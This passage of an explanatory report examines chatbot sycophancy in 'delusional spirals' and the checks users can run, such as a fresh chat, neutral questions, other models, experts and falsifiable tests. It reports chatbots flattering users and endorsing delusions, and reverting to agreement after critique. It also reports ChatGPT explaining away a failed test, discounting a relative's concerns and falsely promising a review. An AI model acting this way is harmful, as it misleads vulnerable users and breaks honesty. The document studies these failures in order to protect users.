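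The effects varied. One person wrote that AI always helped them out of a spiral of worry, and another that ChatGPT had begun refusing their requests for reassurance. Barkhuff chose posts by keyword and analyzed them alone, so the numbers can't show how common these effects are. But the posts are good evidence that a person can recognize that asking for reassurance is unhelpful and still do it. *Position* (2025), which discusses chatbots' answers to health questions, makes the same point about people with anxiety and adds that many don't know they have a disorder.

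This account could explain why Brooks kept asking for reality checks. Each reassurance may have calmed him for only a few hours, though that doesn't mean he had OCD.

Reassurance that soon wears off could still help sustain a false belief. When Brooks asked whether he sounded crazy, ChatGPT's "no" both soothed a fear about his mind and supported his theory. The fear could return the next day, while the endorsement stayed in the conversation and influenced the chatbot's later replies. In that case, his doubts would have kept the spiral going without making him more certain. This possibility lies between the weak claim and the strong one. To test it, researchers would need to measure a user's confidence just after each reassurance and again some time later.

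The comparison with OCD is limited because people with OCD usually want their obsession to be untrue and are reassured that it is, whereas a person with a grand theory often wants the theory to be true and is reassured that it is true.

### When people lose insight

Clinicians use "insight" to mean a person's ability to recognize that a belief may be mistaken or a sign of illness. Someone who has lost insight may still ask "Could I be deluded?" without considering that the answer could be yes.

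The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the Human Line Project's survey. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 reports of harm to mental health, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians read each report and found signs of delusional beliefs in 55.1 percent and a loss of insight in 40.5 percent.

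Loss of insight was 37.9 percentage points more common in reports by other people than in first-hand reports, which works out to about 60 percent versus 22 percent. The first-hand figure may be too low, because people who have lost insight are less likely to notice or report it. But relatives may also be more likely to report the most severe cases.

Two clinicians rated each report and agreed about insight in 76.8 percent of cases. A third settled any disagreements. The reports were short, written afterwards and not checked against medical records. The people who submitted them had chosen to report harm, so 40.5 percent is not an estimate for all chatbot users, or even for everyone who has been through a spiral.

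Still, if a large minority of these people had lost insight, they can't all have been deliberately looking for faults in an argument, as Rucker and Petty's participants were. A person without insight may voice a doubt that assumes the delusion is true, like the user who suspected that something had implanted a false memory.

Worsening illness could also make a person ask more anxious questions and hold the belief more firmly, without either causing the other. We can't tell from the survey whether this happens, because its form for relatives and friends covered changes in behavior, isolation and belief in a conscious AI, but not whether the person had ever questioned what the chatbot told them.

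## What a user can do: checks that bring in independent evidence

A user can judge any check, from repeating a question to running a physical test, by its likelihood ratio. This is how many times more likely the result would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

### What a "yes" and a "no" are worth

In an earlier example, a user heard "yes" three times and became 91 percent sure of her theory, or odds of 10 to 1. Suppose she checks once more, and any chatbot approves a true theory 95 percent of the time. The chatbot in her current conversation also approves 90 percent of false theories, while one in a fresh conversation, with none of the history, approves 30 percent of them.

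| Where she asks | False theories it approves | Her confidence after a "yes" | Her confidence after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running conversation | 90 percent | 91 percent | 83 percent |
| Fresh conversation | 30 percent | 97 percent | 42 percent |

A "no" from the fresh chatbot divides her odds by 14 (70/5), while a "no" from the running conversation only halves them (10/5). A "yes" from the running conversation barely changes her odds. A "yes" from the fresh chatbot multiplies them by about 3.2, which is useful but far from conclusive, because three in ten false theories would get the same answer.

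She would do better still to return to her original 10 percent before asking the fresh chatbot, because the three earlier "yes" answers should hardly have moved her from it. A "no" would then leave her below 1 percent, and a "yes" would raise her to only 26 percent.

Real users don't know these rates, but they can roughly estimate the most important one, which is how often the chatbot approves false theories. A user could invent five theories that are as ambitious as her own but that she knows are nonsense, and present them in the same way. If the chatbot approves four or five of them, its approval of her own theory is very little evidence that it's true.

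Simply discounting the praise is less helpful. In a LessWrong thread, *You can get LLMs to say almost anything you want*, someone who uses chatbots to review their writing says that most models flatter so much that "you have to meaningfully adjust downwards." That works only if good writing gets more praise than bad writing, because otherwise the writer can't tell from the praise which kind they have written.

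### Asking the same chatbot

Asking the chatbot again is the easiest check, but it adds the least independent evidence because the chatbot's earlier answers influence its later ones. Repetition can also produce a "yes" by chance. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which users kept insisting on false statements, such as "a square has five sides." Depending on the model, 0.08 to 12.3 percent of replies affirmed the false statement, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

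If 12.3 percent of replies are "yes," ten independent replies would include at least one "yes" about 73 percent of the time. A user who keeps asking until she gets the answer she hopes for would usually succeed, even when the model has the information needed to identify the claim as false. A change in the answer is a warning sign if nobody has added a new fact.

Demanding honesty from a chatbot can work briefly. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model with simulated delusional users. The model pushed back explicitly when Luthra told it to be honest, told it that its replies had made the user more confident, or had it assess itself mid-conversation. But once the simulated user resumed the original line of conversation, the models went back to affirming the claims within a few turns,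 even though they correctly criticized the same claims in isolation. Luthra ran most of these trials on Haiku 5.5 alone, so other models may keep pushing back for longer.

A user who demands honesty from a chatbot should stop at the first candid answer and discuss it with another person. If the chatbot returns to its old position a few messages later without new evidence, the user has no reason to discard its earlier "no".

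Accusing the chatbot of flattery is a weaker check because it changes the subject from the belief to the chatbot. A model that yields to accusations will confess whether or not it has been flattering the user, so its confession is weak evidence. The check fails most clearly when the confession comes with a new story, as it did for Torres.

Some users ask for criticism instead. One user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* recommends asking "What am I overlooking?" and "What are my weak points?" These questions make criticism the agreeable response, which avoids the flattery. But a chatbot can write a case against anything, so getting one is almost no evidence that the belief is false. Someone who treats it as a verdict could abandon a true belief.

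The specific objections may still be useful if the user checks them elsewhere. If Brooks had asked for the best case against chronoarithmics, the chatbot might have named an established theorem that contradicted it, which he could have shown to a mathematician. This check fails when the objections are vague or concern the presentation instead of the claim. It also fails if the user asks the same chatbot to answer the objections, because it probably will.

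### Asking a neutral question

Wording matters because a user's message often reveals the answer she wants. The best experiment on this is *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They turned each into ten statements with the same content. Some were plain claims, and others began with phrases such as "I believe that..." or "I am convinced that..." GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 questions and statements ten times. Two AI graders scored every answer for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

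Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Answers to statements scored higher by 24 percentage points of the scale, and their scores rose with the user's certainty. "I believe" drew more sycophancy than a plain claim, and "I am convinced" drew slightly more than "I believe". Attributing the opinion to "the user" instead of "I" lowered the scores a little.

Dubois and colleagues then tried to make the statements safer by changing what the model did with them. The table shows how much each method lowered the odds of a higher sycophancy score, as calculated from their published estimates.

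| What happened before the model answered | Reduction in the odds of a higher score |
|---|---|
| A separate model turned the statement into a question and passed on only the question | 81 percent |
| The same model turned the statement into a question, then answered it | 62 percent |
| The model received an instruction to answer without being sycophantic | 46 percent |
| The model changed "I believe" to "the user believes" | 21 percent |

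The last row comes from a separate comparison that included only first-person statements, where the instruction not to be sycophantic achieved about 50 percent. That instruction therefore did more than rewriting a claim as a stranger's but less than turning it into a question. The separate model probably worked best because the answering model never saw the user's opinion. A user can get the same effect by typing the neutral question into a new chat that doesn't contain her opinion.

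Responses to questions score low on "excessive agreement" partly because a question states no opinion for the model to agree with. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment shows that neutral questions reduce flattery, but not that they make a chatbot better at telling true claims from false ones. Dubois and colleagues tested single messages, and they caution that long conversations may differ.

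Phrasing a belief as a question isn't enough, either, because a question like "Do I sound crazy?" reveals the hoped-for answer as plainly as a statement would. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) measured how much such hints matter in 106 models from more than twenty companies. The models had to answer yes or no to questions about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to buy or rent a home. Parikh asked about both options in each decision so that a model's own preference would cancel out.

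When the user asked neutrally whether an option was the better choice, the models said yes 48 percent of the time. When the user said it was the better choice, the models agreed 41 percent of the time if the user added "right?" and 68 percent of the time if the user added "maybe?". Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more often with the tentative version than with the confident one.

So a user who voices a hope hesitantly may get more encouragement than one who asks neutrally. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because "Buying is the better choice, maybe?" can mean "Might it be better?", which can fairly be answered yes. When the wording left less room for this reading, "maybe?" raised agreement by only 3.6 points over the neutral question. None of the decisions had a right answer, so the extra agreement was not necessarily wrong.

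Parikh's results also show why a user can't judge a model by whether it resists an obvious request for approval. In five of six model families, the older releases agreed as much or more when the user added "right?", while the newest ones agreed less. But when the user wrote "I've settled on" an option and then asked whether it was better, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, was 28 points less likely to agree after "right?" but 48 points more likely after "I've settled on it."

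The safest wording leaves out what the user hopes, fears or has already decided. One Reddit user in the study of users' own tactics suggests asking for the benefits and drawbacks of something, because the chatbot "can't predict what you want to hear." But a chatbot can list benefits even for a worthless theory, so for a factual claim it is more informative to ask how likely the claim is to be true and what would show it to be false.

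### Starting a fresh conversation

A new chat removes the chatbot's earlier endorsements, but only if nothing carries over from the old one. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* explains how this has become harder to ensure. The original ChatGPT could draw on only about 3,000 words, so it soon lost access to early messages. Some current models can take in more than a million tokens, or pieces of text, and several products carry personal details from one conversation to the next. The user needs to switch off memory and any saved instructions that describe her project. If the chatbot uses a name or term from the old chat that she hasn't typed in the new one, it still has access to earlier information.

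To create the delusional history in that experiment, a researcher spent 116 turns with GPT-5 playing Lee, a withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. Three of the five models tended to do worse as they received more of this history, so their users would benefit from starting a new conversation.

A fresh chat is better for checking whether a theory is true than for noticing whether its author is unwell, because it leaves out the earlier conversation. A neutral question about a theorem doesn't show that the person asking hasn't slept for three days. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, which became more careful, often acknowledged earlier mistakes in the conversation as their own and used the established relationship to steer Lee towards help. A fresh chat would have removed the material that prompted this.

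Lee's experiment also suggests how a user could spoil the check. A history in which GPT-5 had written the chatbot's side made three other models' replies worse. If she pastes a chatbot's defence into a new chat, the new model receives the text as hers and not as its own, but the text still brings in the old arguments and shows which answer she favors. If this raised the rate of false approvals from 30 percent back to 90, a "no" would again only halve her odds. She should paste the claim and any data, and leave out the praise, the history and the chatbot's replies to objections.

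### Asking another company's model

Models can respond very differently to the same delusion. In *AI induced psychosis*, Hua (2025) tested several models with simulated delusional users. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called one user's idea "a Copernican-level shift in perspective," whereas Moonshot's Kimi K2 told a user to seek "immediate clinical help." When Moore and colleagues replayed real conversations, about 11 percent of GPT-5.4 Mini's replies and about 70 percent of Grok 4.20's showed delusional behaviors such as endorsing the user's belief.

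That gap makes the choice of model important, but personal impressions are a poor guide. For example, a Reddit user annoyed by sycophancy wrote, "I switched to Grok AI and it is doing everything right." A good score on one measure isn't enough either. Qwen 3.5's smallest tested version showed about as little delusional behavior as GPT-5.4 Mini, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5 percent of the replies where it should have, compared with 63.2 percent for GPT-5.4.

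Two companies' models are also less independent than two people who have never met. Developers train them on much of the same public text and then tune them to please people with similar tastes. Parikh found signs of this common cause in four sets of openly published models, where researchers can test each stage of training. None of them agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?" before the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, but all of them did afterwards. In one, OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of a stated preference on agreement grew from 19 to 42 points, most sharply during preference tuning.

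A second model's opinion is worth less than it seems if both models make the same errors. Suppose each model approves 30 percent of false theories, and 90 percent of true theories are approved by both. If their errors were independent, both would approve only 9 percent of false theories (0.3 × 0.3). Two "yes" answers would then multiply the user's odds by 10 and raise her confidence from 10 percent to about 53 percent. But if the second model approves 80 percent of the false theories that the first wrongly approves, both approve 24 percent of all false theories. Two "yes" answers then raise her confidence to only 29 percent, compared with 26 percent after one.

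Consulting more models is also risky because she may stop when one agrees. If each consultation has a 30 percent chance of producing a "yes" to a false theory, five independent consultations would produce at least one "yes" 83 percent of the time. Suppose she is 91 percent confident in her theory and hears "no", "no" and then "yes". If she counts only the "yes", her confidence rises to 97 percent, but if she counts all three answers, it falls to about 14 percent. She can protect herself by deciding beforehand how many models to ask and writing down every answer.

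### Asking a person who knows the subject

An expert is less likely to make the same errors as a chatbot. A mathematician has learned from proofs that failed, has a reputation to protect and gains nothing from keeping the conversation going. If she would endorse 80 percent of true theories and only 2 percent of false ones, her endorsement would multiply the odds that the user's theory is true by 40, raising the user's confidence from 10 percent to 82 percent.

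Asking an expert to check a theory usually fails because the expert never examines it. Busy people ignore long emails about revolutionary theories, and they would ignore most of the correct ones too, so silence is little evidence either way. Friends may answer out of kindness. A polite reply that praises the sender's passion but mentions no specific step of the argument is a sign that nobody has examined the argument.

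A narrow question is more likely to get an answer. Few number theorists would read a 60-page manuscript, but a graduate student or someone on a mathematics forum might say whether one equation on page 3 is correct. The user should write the question herself, because a chatbot's polished version may hide the weak step. She should also accept the answer rather than ask the chatbot to rebut it.

People close to the user often lack the expertise to judge her theory, but they can see that she has stopped sleeping or is spending her savings. Their opinion is good evidence about her condition and weaker evidence about her mathematics. A chatbot can use their limited knowledge of the theory to discount their opinion, as ChatGPT did when it told Brooks that his brother had not been there for the whole process.

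### A test that could fail

The most independent check is a result that neither the user nor the chatbot controls. In Batista and Griffiths's version of the 2-4-6 puzzle, people found the rule most often when the chatbot drew its sequences at random. As in any good test, those sequences could contradict a wrong guess, and nobody had chosen them to suit it. For example, a method that breaks encryption should recover a message that somebody else has encrypted and whose contents the user doesn't know. A chatbot's claim to have run simulations is not such a test, because the chatbot can report success whatever happened.

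Micky Small's planned meetings with her soulmate were good tests, because he was almost certain not to turn up if he didn't exist. He didn't turn up, but ChatGPT explained the first failure and set another date. A user can guard against this by writing down, before the test, what she expects, by when, and what result would make her give up the belief. It is also safer to interpret the result without the chatbot. If the explanation for a failure appears only afterwards and would excuse any other failure equally well, the belief has still been shown false, and the user is being talked out of accepting that.

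Some claims are too dangerous to test, but a user may already know enough to reject them. According to Psychiatric Times (2025), Torres finally became suspicious when ChatGPT assured him that he could bend reality and fly off tall buildings. He already had overwhelming evidence that people can't fly. When a chatbot is wrong about something a user knows well, she has reason to trust it less about things she can't check.

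### How spirals ended for people at Stanford's interviews

*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first nine participants in a Stanford study of people who went through such spirals. The researchers recruited them from an online community and interviewed each for 60 to 90 minutes. Many had begun with practical tasks, then moved on to emotional support, role-play or developing large theories with the chatbot. Some came to see it as an intellectual authority. Several publicized their ideas, contacted outsiders or pursued patents, and participants described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

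Objections from other people, including relatives, often failed to end a spiral because participants rejected them. Yang and colleagues call the end of a spiral "the break," which one participant described by saying, "I was just wrong." Another regained some distance by starting "to do things that have nothing to do with technology." Someone else tried to get help analyzing the spiral from the chatbot that had caused it.

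Nine recollections can't show which way out of a spiral is most common or most reliable. Everyone interviewed had also recognized their spiral, so the interviews leave out anyone still in one. But the better-documented endings fit the same pattern. A second chatbot ended Brooks's belief, an empty bookstore ended Small's, and Chad Nicholls recognized his situation in a television report about Brooks. The report showed Nicholls a chatbot praising someone else's false discovery, which he couldn't have seen in his own conversation. Other people's transcripts show how freely a chatbot approves false claims, which a user needs to know.

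### Why users can't be the only safeguard

These checks are all hardest to do when a person's judgment is weakest. She has to doubt a belief that feels certain, describe it neutrally when she badly wants it to be true, and accept a stranger's "no" over weeks of encouragement. An exhausted person may not manage this, and someone who has lost insight may not see why she should. A user who is 99 percent sure also has little reason to spend an afternoon checking.

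It helps to choose the check in advance and tie it to an action instead of a feeling. While she is calm, a user could resolve to ask a fresh chatbot and then a person a neutral question before she spends money, contacts an authority or cuts off a friend because of something a chatbot told her. She then only has to notice that she is about to act, even if she feels no doubt. Nobody has tested whether people keep such resolutions during a spiral.

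### What developers can do

Developers can reduce sycophancy for all users, including those who never think to check. The clearest evidence is the difference between models, such as GPT-5's improvement on GPT-4o in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. Instructions can also help. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o was less than half as effective at promoting conspiracy theories when told to use only accurate arguments.

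*Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's plain-language summary of the question experiment, suggests that developers have models rephrase a user's statement as a question before answering. Users would then not have to rephrase it themselves, but Dubois and colleagues warn that this might change what a user meant or make replies seem cold to someone who needs comfort.

Outsiders need to measure any improvement, and they need to keep changing the tests. Parikh points out that if developers train a model on one form of leading question, the model will pass tests that use that form but still give way to a tentative user. Companies also choose which of their own results to publish, and Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that they tend to choose findings that make them look good.

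New York and California have passed laws on reminders that a chatbot isn't human, but the evidence for such reminders is poor. MSUToday (2026) notes that people who feel attached to chatbots generally know what they are talking to, and that knowing this doesn't prevent the attachment. A reminder might even encourage someone to confide more. In University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius warns that telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human may make them feel "even more alone." These warnings describe possible harm, not measured harm. A reminder also does nothing to correct a false theory, and the experiment on warning labels found no detectable effect from a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI.

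Limiting how much history a model uses is more promising for some products than others. Longer histories brought more delusional behavior from GPT-5.4, but Lee's history made two models more careful. A developer could avoid choosing between limiting and keeping the history by having a second model assess the claim without it and another check the whole conversation for signs of distress. Dubois and colleagues got an 81 percent reduction from a separate model, which is encouraging for assessing the claim without the history, but they tested single messages about debatable topics, not delusions.

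Some problems need a human. Adler describes how Brooks, after trying and failing to report ChatGPT within the chat, wrote to OpenAI's support staff about severe psychological harm. The reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He asked them to escalate the case and got a general message about chatbots' errors, which advised him to approach ChatGPT critically. A third attempt went no better. Adler recommends that companies staff support teams to handle such reports. He also recommends giving chatbots an accurate list of their own features and testing whether they describe those features honestly, which would have prevented ChatGPT's false promise of a review.

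Others want people involved earlier. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for chatbots to be connected directly to crisis lines, clinics and licensed professionals, with records that let independent reviewers find where an intervention failed. Researchers quoted by Stanford University (2026) propose filters that flag potentially harmful conversations, as well as legal standards for when to escalate them. They acknowledge that this would reduce privacy, since a system has to examine intimate conversations to detect a delusion. None of these proposals comes with a trial showing that human review shortens spirals.

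If advice to users replaced better products, it would let companies off too lightly and shift the blame to the people they have harmed. But users need advice in the meantime, because developers' measures take time, their effects vary between models, and no update reaches an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded. A person whose chatbot has just told her that she has changed mathematics needs something she can do that evening, and asking a neutral question in a new chat takes about five minutes.
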